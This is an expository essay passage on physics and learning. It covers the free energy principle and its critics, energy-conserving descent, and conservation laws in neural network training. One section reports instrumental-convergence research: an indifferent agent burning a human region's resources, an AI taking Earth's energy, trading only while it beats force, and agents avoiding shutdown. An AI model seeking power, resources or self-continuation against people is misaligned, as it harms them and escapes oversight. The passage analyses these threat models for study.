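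Reproduction could also supply the selector missing from Boyd and colleagues' account. If devices used the work they extracted to copy themselves, those with better models would leave more copies, and nobody would have to compare them. This would be natural selection with work as the reward, but the reward might be too small to matter. Over 100 tosses of the 70% coin, the device with the right model gains about $15\,k_BT$ more than the overconfident one, which is less than the energy in a single molecule of ATP. A bacterium uses billions of ATP molecules to divide. Accurate prediction would affect its reproduction far more by helping it find food or avoid poison than through the work it could extract from the signals themselves.

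## Does the free energy principle derive inference from physics?

The free energy principle has a much wider scope than the results about extracting work and driving matter, which apply only to particular devices and materials. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced it with colleagues in 2006 as a theory of the brain, and later extended it to every "thing" that differs statistically from its surroundings. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a thing exists and works out what it must then do, whereas theories in biology often concern what things must do in order to exist. The paper concludes that the inside of a thing will look as if it were inferring what lies beyond its boundary.

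*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) says the principle began as an intuitive argument about survival. A living fish is nearly always in water, so being on land is a surprising state for a fish, and a fish that stays alive must avoid surprising states on average. It can't calculate how surprising a state is, because that would require complete knowledge of its environment. But it could reduce its variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. In 2013 Friston tried to derive the same conclusion from equations of motion.

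### The argument, step by step

Friston starts with an equation for how the state of the world changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega.$$

Here $x$ lists every temperature, position or concentration that matters, $f$ is the average push on them, and $\omega$ is rapid random noise. He assumes that the system has a steady state, a probability distribution $p(x)$ that stays the same while the system keeps moving. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, explain that the 2013 version assumed an ergodic system so that this distribution would be well defined. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, makes a similar assumption and jokes that NESS, short for "nonequilibrium steady state", could also stand for "Nearly Ergodic Steady-State".

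He then rewrites the push in terms of surprise, $L(x) = -\ln p(x)$, which is high for improbable states:

$$f(x) = -\Gamma\,\nabla L(x) + Q\,\nabla L(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which surprise rises fastest, and $\Gamma$ is the strength of the noise. The first term therefore pushes the system towards more probable states. The matrix $Q$ turns the gradient sideways, so the second term makes the system circulate among equally probable states, as a heartbeat does. (There is a further correction if $Q$ varies from state to state.)

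For example, suppose a temperature is a distance $x$ from its average and drifts back at a rate equal to $x$, and $\Gamma$ is 1. The steady state is a bell curve with a variance of 1, so $L$ is $x^2/2$ plus a constant and its slope is $x$. The drift, $-x$, is therefore a descent on surprise, whether or not the temperature is that of a living thing.

The next assumption is a Markov blanket. If $\mu$ is the state of the inside, $\eta$ the state of the outside and $b$ the state of the boundary, then

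$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

The boundary, or Markov blanket, consists of *sensory* states, which the inside doesn't influence directly, and *active* states, which the outside doesn't influence directly. Friston justifies the blanket by locality, arguing that if forces have a short range, distant systems can affect each other only through what lies between them.

A garden shed illustrates the rest of the argument. The inside is the air in the shed, the boundary is the wall, and the outside is the air in the garden. Suppose that when the wall is one degree warmer than its average, the garden is typically two degrees warmer than its average, and the air in the shed half a degree warmer. The garden's typical deviation is then four times the shed's, so the typical temperature inside determines the typical temperature outside. Friston uses such a map to treat the inside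 as encoding a belief about the outside. An inside deviation of $\mu$ represents a probability distribution $q_\mu(\eta)$ over the outside deviation $\eta$, centred on $4\mu$.

The variational free energy is the surprise of the boundary's state plus the KL divergence from this belief to the correct distribution:

$$F(\mu, b) = L(b) + D\big(q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\big).$$

If the wall is three degrees above average, the garden is typically six degrees above average, with a standard deviation of, say, one degree. Suppose the air in the shed is one degree above average. It encodes a belief that is centred on the garden being four degrees above average, and if that belief also has a standard deviation of one degree, the divergence is $(6-4)^2/2 = 2$ nats. As the wall warms the air to 1.5 degrees above average, the centre of the belief moves to six degrees and the divergence falls to zero,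 so ordinary heat conduction looks like the correction of a mistaken belief.

### Does every boundary form a Markov blanket?

Friston's early work treated two conditions as one. The first is that the inside and outside of a system don't directly influence each other. The second is that they are statistically independent once the current state of the boundary is known. Using linear systems with only four variables, Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

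The wall of the shed is the only connection between the garden and the air inside, but their temperatures are not independent given the wall's current temperature. The wall may be at 15 degrees on a morning when the garden is warming up and again on an evening when it is cooling down. In the morning the garden is warmer than the wall and the air in the shed, which lags behind, is cooler than the wall, while in the evening the reverse is true. So even someone who knows the wall's temperature can learn about the garden from the air in the shed. In a simple linear model, where the wall follows the garden and the air in the shed follows the wall at the same rate, the correlation between the temperatures inside and outside is 0.41 overall and −0.58 among moments when the wall has the same temperature.

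Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accept in their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, that the two conditions are different. They say the principle applies only where both hold, and admit that early versions didn't make this explicit. They identify forms of circulating flow for which the wiring does produce a blanket. The principle's scope therefore depends on how common those forms are.

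*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) looks for Markov blankets in the simplest suitable systems, linear ones with weak connections. A boundary variable that influences both the inside and the outside generally violates the blanket condition by an amount proportional to the product of the two influences. The violation is small when connections are very weak, but it is exactly zero only in special cases. The principle also requires that the circulating flow not cross the boundary, which in these systems happens only if the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically. Aguilera and colleagues point out that living things depend on asymmetry, for instance to regulate the energy and matter they exchange with their surroundings.

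Locality guarantees a blanket at thermal equilibrium if all interactions are between pairs. The energy then splits into one part that involves only the inside and the boundary and another that involves only the boundary and the outside. Probabilities at equilibrium depend on energy, so they split in the same way. This is why the ring of cells around a region was a blanket in the earlier example of a local Hamiltonian. But living organisms are not at thermal equilibrium. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, simulated networks of six magnetic spins in which the inside and outside had no direct connection. Networks with symmetric connections had a perfect blanket. Among networks with asymmetric connections, those that produced more entropy, and so were further from equilibrium, tended to be further from having a blanket.

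Defenders of the principle reply that six variables are too few. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that blankets don't follow from wiring in general, but expect them in large systems with local interactions. In the linear case, their condition is that two lists of numbers have no non-zero entries in the same place. One list describes how the circulating flow links the outside to the sensory states, and the other describes how the sensory states depend statistically on the inside. If each list has 20 places and five non-zero entries placed at random, the chance of no overlap is 19%. With 1,000 places it is about 98%. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) goes further, concluding that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones.

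The calculation with random lists is less reassuring than it looks, because a thin boundary touches both the inside and the outside, so the same boundary variables may well appear in both lists. The lists are less likely to overlap if the boundary is thick, with an outer layer linked to the outside and an inner layer linked to the inside. Heins and Da Costa also assume that statistical dependencies are local, which is close to assuming that blankets exist. They say these conditions should be checked in realistic models.

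### Histories instead of states

The problem with the shed arose from considering the wall at a single moment. Someone with a complete record of the wall's temperature would know whether it was warming or cooling, and could learn nothing more about the garden from the air in the shed. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) reformulates the free energy principle in this way, using the probabilities of whole paths through time instead of momentary states.

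The wiring then does most of the work. Suppose the outside can influence the sensory states but not the active ones, the inside can influence the active states but not the sensory ones, and the random noises are independent. The probability of a complete history is a product of the probabilities of all its small steps. Each step involves either the outside and the boundary or the inside and the boundary, so apart from the starting conditions

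$$p(\text{history}) = g(\eta, b)\,h(\mu, b),$$

where the symbols now stand for whole paths. This makes the inside and outside independent once the boundary's path is known. The path version also no longer needs a steady state, so it applies to things that grow, age or die. Ergodicity drops out of the argument, while locality still provides the wiring.

This is an improvement, but it changes what counts as a boundary. For a cell, the blanket is now the membrane's history over some period, rather than the membrane at a single moment.

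The path version also divides things into kinds, which partly answers the complaint that the principle doesn't distinguish a brain from a rock. *Inert* things have no active states. *Active* things do, and if they are large enough for random noise to average out, they look as if they were keeping down expected cost minus expected information gain, where cost is how improbable a sensory path is for a thing of that kind. In *strange* things, active states affect the inside only through sensory states, so the inside has to infer its own actions as well as the rest of the world. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange things may be suited to describing sentient behaviour. But a thermostat would seem to count as strange by its wiring alone, since its heater affects its control circuit only through the thermometer.

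### Does the inside hold beliefs?

Even a perfect blanket is not enough to show that the inside encodes beliefs about the outside. Friston claimed in 2013 that every system with such a blanket has a suitable belief $q_\mu(\eta)$, that the divergence of this belief from the correct distribution has a slope of zero, and that the two distributions are therefore equal. Biehl and colleagues disproved the first claim by finding a system that satisfies both blanket conditions but has no such belief. They also showed that the last step doesn't follow, because a slope of zero everywhere means only that the divergence is constant. In one of their examples, that constant can be arbitrarily large.

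Friston and colleagues answer that the size of the error doesn't matter as long as it stays constant. That is reasonable up to a point, since a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high still shows changes in temperature correctly. But they add that nothing guarantees a constant error. They conclude that settling into a steady state "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference", a much weaker claim than that such systems infer the state of their surroundings.

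In later versions, the belief depends on the *average* state of the inside for a given state of the boundary, so Biehl and colleagues' counterexample doesn't apply. But they point out that this average is a function of the boundary alone. If the wall is three degrees above average, we can work out the belief about the garden without looking inside the shed. And if the blanket condition holds, the air in the shed can't predict the garden any better than the wall does. So it is unclear in what sense the inside holds the belief.

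Averaging causes another problem. At a given wall temperature, the air in the shed is sometimes warming and sometimes cooling, and the average may describe neither case. Aguilera and colleagues show that the average motion for a given boundary state generally differs from the motion of the average, even in linear systems. With weak connections, the two agreed only when there was no noise and the agent watched its environment without affecting it. In a two-variable example, the real system spirals in towards a point while the average flow leads away from it. Friston and colleagues respond that the inference interpretation holds only on average, much as neuroscientists average many recordings to measure a brain's response to a stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues object that an average which discards the system's history gives little information about what any individual system will do.

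Two philosophical criticisms concern what can be concluded from a blanket. In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that the literature confuses two kinds of blanket. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables in a model that a statistician can use to work out which other variables she can ignore. Friston's blankets are also supposed to be boundaries that control the flow of influence between a thing and its surroundings. Finding a blanket of the first kind doesn't establish that there is one of the second, as the earlier comparison of wiring and statistics showed.

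Vicente Raja and colleagues had described a "Markov blanket trick" the year before. If someone can draw a blanket around almost any system after the fact and then describe the inside as inferring the outside, it is hard to see what observation could count against that description. Friston and colleagues partly agree, calling the principle "(almost) tautological" and, as mathematics, unfalsifiable. They say it becomes testable when someone proposes a specific *generative model*, which describes how hidden causes produce a particular thing's sensory states.

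Finding a blanket is also hard in practice. Just 20 parts can be labelled as inside, boundary or outside in about 3.5 billion ways, and the right labels can change over time, as when a flame moves along a fuse. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) avoids searching every labelling. It fits a model in which a few hidden variables drive all the observed parts, and each part follows the variables for the inside, the boundary or the outside. A part can change its label, but it can't jump directly from inside to outside. The method could be useful for summarising complicated systems. But it assumes that the hidden variables have a blanket structure, so finding a blanket doesn't show that the free energy principle is right about the system.

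### A test on chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, reports what seems to be the first direct test of the blanket condition in a system resembling a population of organisms. He simulated two chemicals diffusing across a surface. One, the activator, makes more of itself by consuming the other. Under the right conditions, it forms round spots that grow, divide, compete for the second chemical and die.

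In the main run, Pearson collected 96,315 instances of a spot from 500 snapshots. He measured the average amount of activator in each spot's core and in a ring just outside it, and estimated the mutual information between the two at 0.075 nats. If the boundary were a blanket, this dependence should disappear once the state of the boundary is known.

He described the boundary by the flux of the two chemicals across it. Fixing the flux increased the dependence by 73%, to 0.130 nats, probably because flux depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so fixing it ties them together. For example, if we know that the inside is 3 units higher than the outside, and that the inside is at 5, we can work out that the outside is at 2. When Pearson fixed the concentrations at the boundary instead, the dependence fell by 19%, to 0.061 nats, which is still far from the zero that a blanket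 requires. The result for flux held up in separate simulations and with a different way of outlining the spots.

Pearson then widened the boundary into a band of the surrounding fluid and measured the dependence between the core and what lay beyond it. As a control, he did the same for disks of equal size where there was no spot. A typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels.

| Width of the band (pixels) | Dependence for empty disks (nats) | Dependence for spots (nats) |
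|---|---|---|
| No band, only the flux | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | about 0 | 0.032 |
| 24 | about 0 | about 0 |

A band slightly thicker than a spot's radius therefore separates the inside from the outside almost perfectly. This supports the idea that local interactions produce thick blankets in large systems. But the empty disks also have blankets, and theirs are thinner. The blanket is a property of the fluid, as one would expect in any system with short-range interactions, so having one doesn't distinguish the spots as things that infer.

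Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards. A much cruder quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve. The equations that govern the chemicals contain no beliefs, so a well-behaved free energy is evidence only that someone has found a generative model that fits, not that the spots perform inference.

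The test has limits, most of which Pearson acknowledges. He summarised each side by a single number and studied one model under one set of conditions. His equations omit the random noise that Friston's include. Most importantly, he looked at single moments, so the results don't apply to the version of the principle that uses the boundary's whole history.

### Quantum systems and cultured neurons

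Fields and colleagues extend the free energy principle to quantum theory. They divide an isolated quantum system into two parts that are not entangled, so each part has a definite state. The parts interact only through their boundary, which they treat as a limited number of bits that each side can read and write. This boundary replaces the Markov blanket, and each side counts as an observer that tries to predict the next bits it will read. They conclude that in this setting the free energy principle is asymptotically equivalent to unitarity, the rule that an isolated quantum system never loses information about its past.

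If the free energy principle is equivalent to unitarity, it is as secure as quantum theory. But unitarity holds for every isolated system, whether or not it contains anything that learns, so an equivalent principle can't explain why some parts of the world learn and others don't.

In 2023, Takuya Isomura and colleagues tested whether the free energy principle could predict how networks of living rat neurons learn. They grew the neurons on a grid of electrodes, each of which delivered pulses determined by a mixture of two hidden signals. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. The researchers fitted a generative model to the networks' early activity and used it to predict how their responses and connections would change later. The changes reduced variational free energy, as the model predicted. Drugs that made the neurons more or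 less excitable disrupted the separation of the signals, which the researchers interpreted as a change in the network's prior beliefs.

This is good evidence that the model describes how these neurons adapt, but weaker evidence for the general principle, because for networks of this kind the free energy is another way of writing a standard rule for how neurons adjust their connections. If the prediction had failed, the researchers could have rejected the generative model and kept the principle.

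In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultured human and mouse neurons to a simple version of *Pong*. The neurons received a regular signal when their paddle hit the ball and an irregular one when it missed. Their rallies grew longer over a session, while cultures without this feedback didn't improve in the same way. The researchers had expected this from the free energy principle, since neurons that avoid surprise should act to avoid the irregular signal. A simpler explanation may be that the irregular signal disrupts the pattern of activity that came before a miss, while the regular one leaves a successful pattern in place. The neurons would then settle into good play much as the driven magnets settled into arrangements that their magnetic fields hardly disturbed. The experiment shows that the cultures can adapt to feedback, but it doesn't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

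### Derivation, method or redescription?

The free energy principle does not derive learners from physics. It assumes that there is a thing with a boundary, which is much of what such a derivation would have to explain. Millidge and colleagues note that the theory usually treats the existence of a steady state as an axiom, without explaining how a system reaches one. The principle derives a description of things that already persist, and this description applies to inert objects such as sheds as well as to brains.

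It also explains little about learning. The air in the shed follows the garden's temperature no better after ten years than after one. In the path version, Friston and colleagues consider periods short enough for the rules of motion to stay fixed, and leave the slow learning of parameters to other work. A theory of learning would have to explain how those rules change so that the inside comes to predict the outside better.

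The principle is more useful as a modelling method. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which can be used to calculate where a particular ball will go but doesn't explain how to throw one. Similarly, a researcher can write a generative model for an animal or a culture of neurons, calculate the behaviour that would minimise free energy, and compare it with what is observed. The predictions depend mainly on the generative model, which comes from knowledge of the animal or culture and not from the principle.

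One part of the argument does rest on physics. If influences are local, any information a system's interior holds about its surroundings must have crossed its boundary at some time, unless the two shared it from the start. This limits what any learner can know about its surroundings, and the limit would not hold if distant objects could influence each other directly. But it applies to a shed that warms up as much as to a brain that uses the information, so it does not distinguish learners from other objects.

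## What does energy conservation add to a theory of optimisation?

Energy conservation adds a limit on what an optimiser can do to its surroundings, beyond the limit locality places on what it can know about them. The builders in Flint's sealed chamber can't create energy, so they can keep repairing their house only until their food and power run out. Theorists have used this limit to predict what agents with very different goals will want. They have also used conservation laws to design a search method and to analyse the training of neural networks, but the conserved quantity in the last two cases is calculated from a program's variables and isn't physical energy.

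### Why agents with different goals want the same things

An agent that builds houses and an agent that proves theorems both need energy. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would therefore have a reason to gather resources, whatever their goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical model of this argument.

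In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. Its resources determine which actions are available, and actions can use up resources or produce more. Each region's final state has a score, and the agent always picks the strategy that maximises its utility, which is the sum of these scores.

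Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning the region's score never changes. Let $u$ be the highest total the agent can reach elsewhere without taking resources from that region. If the agent can get resources from the region without permanently losing any, and these would let it achieve more than $u$ elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is because a strategy that takes nothing achieves at most $u$, so it is not optimal. The result also holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

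In the "Bit Universe" example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves the bit permanently disordered, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its own region is 0000, and people live in a region that reads 1010. Using only its own region, the agent can burn two bits and flip the other two to get two ones. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own, so an agent that is indifferent to the people's region will burn all of it.

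The theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent or nearly indifferent to a region, that its utility is the sum of the utilities of separate regions, that it maximises perfectly, and that it can get useful resources without a lasting loss of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system can literally maximise expected utility, that real space has no sharp boundaries between regions, and that their agent stands outside the world it acts on.

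None of these assumptions is a conservation law, and the model allows actions that create resources from nothing. Conservation helps make the theorem's conditions true in our world. If the agent in the Bit Universe could create energy freely, it could flip all its own zeros and would gain nothing from the people's region. The second law of thermodynamics matters just as much. Agents use up thermodynamic free energy rather than energy itself, so an agent that could turn its waste heat back into work could run for ever on the energy it started with.

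Conservation also explains why agents that want the same things can come into conflict. Once one agent burns a barrel of oil, another can't burn it, though both can have a copy of the same algorithm.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares disagree with people who argue that a powerful AI would leave humans alone because there is so much energy elsewhere, since the AI could take the Earth's energy as well. Each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight per day, and plants and other living things hold about $10^8$ joules more. Their argument is good if the agent can always use more energy, but an agent with a modest goal might already have enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also expect an agent to trade with people only as long as trade brings it more than force would.

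Agents can have goals in common even if no resource is conserved. For example, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* examines how likely it is, across many possible goals, that the best strategy avoids being shut down. An agent that stays switched on keeps its options open whether or not energy is conserved. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may not help much with prediction because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer. Amounts of energy are easier to compare, since joules can be added up.

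### Searching without friction

In *gradient descent with momentum*, a common way of training neural networks, the parameters move like a ball over a landscape whose height is the loss, and friction takes away some of the ball's speed at each step. As *Hamiltonian Descent Methods* (Maddison, Paulin and colleagues, 2018) explains, without friction the sum of the kinetic energy and the loss would stay constant, so the ball would roll back and forth for ever. Friction makes that sum keep falling, and the ball approaches a place where the ground is flat. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, write that "damping is needed for any optimization".

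De Luca and Silverstein (2022), in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, found a way to do without it, which they call *energy-conserving descent*. In a simple version, the moving particle gets heavier as the loss falls, like a snowball rolling downhill, and so it slows down without losing energy. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, write the energy as

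$$H = V(\Theta)\,|\Pi|^2, \qquad V = (F - F_0)^{\eta},$$

where $\Theta$ lists the $n$ parameters, $\Pi$ is their momentum, $F$ is the loss, $F_0$ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, and $\eta$ is at least 1. If the energy stays at $E$, the momentum has length $\sqrt{E/V}$. The velocity is $\partial H/\partial \Pi = 2V\Pi$, so the speed is $2\sqrt{EV}$. When $V$ falls by a factor of 100, the speed falls by a factor of 10. But the particle never stops while $V$ is above zero, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

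To work out where the particle spends its time, we have to assume that its motion is chaotic enough to mix. It then spends equal amounts of time in equal volumes of the phase space available at its energy, volumes that Liouville's theorem says the motion preserves. At a given $\Theta$, the momenta with energy up to $E$ fill an $n$-dimensional ball of radius $\sqrt{E/V}$, whose volume is proportional to $(E/V)^{n/2}$. The momenta with energy very close to $E$ fill a thin shell at the ball's surface. We can find the shell's volume by differentiating:

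$$p(\Theta) \;\propto\; \frac{d}{dE}\left(\frac{E}{V}\right)^{n/2} = \frac{n}{2}\,E^{\,n/2-1}\,V^{-n/2}.$$

Since $E$ is constant, the density is proportional to $V^{-n/2}$, which agrees with the formula in the 2023 paper. The 2022 paper uses a different energy, taken from relativity, but its density has almost the same form when the loss is low.

With 100 parameters, a point with half the value of $V$ is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as probable. For an ordinary frictionless ball with energy $E = |\Pi|^2/2 + V$, the same argument gives a density proportional to $(E-V)^{n/2-1}$, so halving $V$ from 2% of $E$ to 1% raises the density by a factor of only 1.6.

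A reversible rule can gather many starting points at low loss, even though it can't shrink a region of phase space, because the possible momenta spread over a larger sphere as the positions crowd together. The momenta gain the entropy that the positions lose, as the air does when a ball rolls downhill.

### When low loss fails to dominate

The density is highest where the loss is lowest, but there are very few points near the minimum. In $n$ dimensions, the amount of space at distance $r$ from the minimum grows as $r^{n-1}$. De Luca and colleagues calculate where these effects balance in a bowl-shaped landscape. The particle is most likely to be found where the loss exceeds its minimum by

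$$\frac{(F_{\min} - F_0)(n-1)}{1 + n(\eta - 1)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 parameters and the guess $F_0$ is too low by 0.01. The typical excess loss is then about 10 with $\eta = 1$, which would be too high to be useful for many problems, and about 0.01 with $\eta = 2$.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* that if the guess $F_0$ is too high, the particle stops when the loss reaches $F_0$, before it finds the minimum. If $F_0$ is too low, the particle never stops.

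The assumption of mixing can fail too. De Luca and Silverstein compare this to a particle in a box with a tiny hole that leads to a much larger space. The particle would eventually spend most of its time outside, but it might take too long to reach the hole. Their program therefore adds random bounces, which change the momentum's direction but not its length. They tested the bounces on a landscape with two equally deep basins, where the particle didn't mix without them. The theory predicted that runs would end in the wider basin 1.93 times as often as in the narrower one, and in 1,000 runs with bounces the ratio was within about 11% of that.

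### How well it works

De Luca and Silverstein tested the method on the Ackley function, a surface covered in local minima. It found the global minimum from 90 of 100 random starting points, while gradient descent with momentum got close from only two. Sun and colleagues explain this kind of advantage using a landscape with two valleys and one parameter. In their model, the time ordinary noisy gradient descent takes to cross between the valleys grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. If the valleys stay the same distance apart, the crossing time for energy-conserving descent grows only logarithmically once the barrier is high, because the particle speeds up as it climbs. But the method needs random reversals, since a particle that starts in the wrong direction would otherwise never turn round. These crossing times are for continuous time and don't yet count the steps a computer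 would need.

The advantage is much smaller on machine learning tasks. The average scores in the 2023 tests included those below. Adam is a widely used method that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

| Task | Energy-conserving descent | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 82.6 | 82.5 | 79.0 |
| Small photographs in 200 categories | 66.4 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
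| Functions of proteins in a network | 74.7 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Eight language tasks | 83.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 |

Energy-conserving descent was more consistent than the other methods but not always the best, and each score is an average of only a few runs.

The most practical use of energy-conserving descent so far may be in physics. Physicists train networks to tell real particle collisions from simulated ones, then use the networks' outputs to correct the simulation. Two networks that start from different random parameters give slightly different corrections, which can hide small effects. In *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference*, De Luca, Nachman and colleagues (2025) used a version of energy-conserving descent that moves at constant speed but turns more sharply where the loss is low. On data from electron–positron collisions, ten networks trained this way had an average error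 of 0.00148, compared with 0.00259 with Adam, even though they tried 100 settings for Adam and only four for their own method. On simulated proton collisions the improvement was much smaller, for example from 0.398 to 0.391.

The "energy" in all these experiments is a number in a program. When the program switches to a new batch of data, the loss changes and the energy would change with it, so the program rescales the momentum to restore the old value. The computer itself still gives off heat, so the method shares only its mathematics with physical energy conservation.

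### Conserved quantities in training

Ordinary training can also conserve something, even though the loss falls. Take a tiny network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that turns an input $x$ into the output $abx$. Suppose there is one training example, with $x = 1$ and a correct output of 20, and the loss is $L = (ab-20)^2/2$. In *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the parameters follow

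$$\frac{da}{dt} = -g\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -g\,a, \qquad \text{where } g = ab - 20.$$

Both $a^2$ and $b^2$ therefore change at the rate $-2g\,ab$, so $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. If training starts at $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, this difference is 9, and the network ends at $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. Many other pairs, such as 20 and 1, give the same output, but gradient flow can't reach them from this start.

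Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, trace such laws to symmetries. Here, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged, as does any other rescaling of this kind. A very small rescaling moves the parameters in the direction $(a, -b)$. The loss doesn't change in that direction, so the gradient must be perpendicular to it:

$$a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 0.$$

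In gradient flow, each parameter's velocity is minus the corresponding component of the gradient, so $a\,\frac{da}{dt} - b\,\frac{db}{dt} = 0$. The left-hand side is half the rate of change of $a^2 - b^2$.

This result resembles Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times. But the two results differ, as Tanaka and Kunin point out, because a force determines an object's acceleration in Newton's mechanics, whereas the gradient determines the velocity in gradient flow. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, add that a symmetry of the loss gives a conservation law of this kind if its direction is the gradient of some function. The direction $(a,-b)$ qualifies because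 it is the gradient of $(a^2-b^2)/2$.

Engineers often add *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter towards zero at a rate $\lambda$. The equations gain the terms $-\lambda a$ and $-\lambda b$, and the conserved quantity then shrinks exponentially:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2) = -2\lambda\,(a^2-b^2), \qquad a^2 - b^2 \;\propto\; e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

With a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0001$, which are realistic settings, the difference halves about every 35,000 steps.

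Steps of finite size break the law too. Without weight decay, a step of size $s$ multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by exactly $1 - s^2g^2$, so small steps barely change it. Large steps can make training oscillate, and Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis show that the oscillation pushes $a$ and $b$ towards equal size. With $s = 0.04$, training in this example can settle only where $a^2 - b^2$ is between −30 and 30. If training starts at $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, the difference is 100, and most of it must disappear before training can settle.

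Kunin and colleagues tested similar predictions on VGG-16, a large image-recognition network. Their predictions accounted for weight decay and finite steps, and matched the measurements almost perfectly. The method still works when training uses random batches of data, because the loss on each batch has the same symmetries. For one version of the network, they could describe 12,751 combinations of parameters.

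These laws describe how a network learns more than what it learns. In the tiny network, the output $ab$ changes at the rate $-g(a^2+b^2)$, so training that starts at $a = 3$ and $b = 0$ is at first 100 times as fast as training that starts at $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$. But the law comes from the network's parametrisation. A network with a single parameter $c$ and output $cx$ can learn the same rules but has no such law. None of this depends on physical energy, so this is also a case of shared mathematics.

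### When a conservation law gets in the way

Energy-conserving descent also conserves quantities other than energy, and this can hinder the search. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) studied why the method had done badly on transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers compare pairs of vectors, and the result doesn't change if both vectors rotate together. The particle in energy-conserving descent has momentum, so Noether's theorem applies directly, and this rotational symmetry gives the particle a conserved angular momentum.

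Angular momentum causes two problems. Since the total energy is fixed, energy that goes into rotation isn't available for reducing the loss. Each extra conserved quantity also confines the particle to a smaller part of phase space, so it can't mix as thoroughly as the theory requires. The random bounces meant to help with mixing can make this worse by adding angular momentum.

Silverstein and colleagues broke the rotational symmetry by adding random vectors to the attention layers, which gave the layers a preferred direction. Energy-conserving descent then became competitive with SOAP, a more elaborate optimiser that needs more memory, on a language model with 124 million parameters. The rotations involve only about 0.5% of the model's parameters, so even a small set of conserved quantities can hinder the whole search.

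## Does the training of neural networks follow laws of thermodynamics?

Gradient flow moves a network's parameters smoothly downhill, but most engineers use *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples. This makes the parameters jitter as they descend, like a grain of pollen sinking through warm water. Several researchers have built on this resemblance to propose laws of thermodynamics for training. The temperatures and entropies in these laws are mostly not physical, but some of the laws are still useful for prediction.

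### From magnets to neural networks

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that works like a disordered magnet. Each neuron $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, as an atom in a magnet points up or down, and the network has an energy

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

To store a picture, the designer makes the connection $w_{ij}$ positive if pixels $i$ and $j$ match and negative if they differ. When a neuron switches to agree with the weighted sum of its inputs, the energy falls, so a network that starts from a damaged picture usually settles into the stored one. A network of 1,000 neurons can hold about 140 random pictures before they interfere with each other.

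David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added noise in 1985. In their *Boltzmann machine*, the probability of a state is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where the temperature $T$ is a setting in the program. The network learns by strengthening the connection between two neurons if they agree more often when the network is shown data than when it runs freely.

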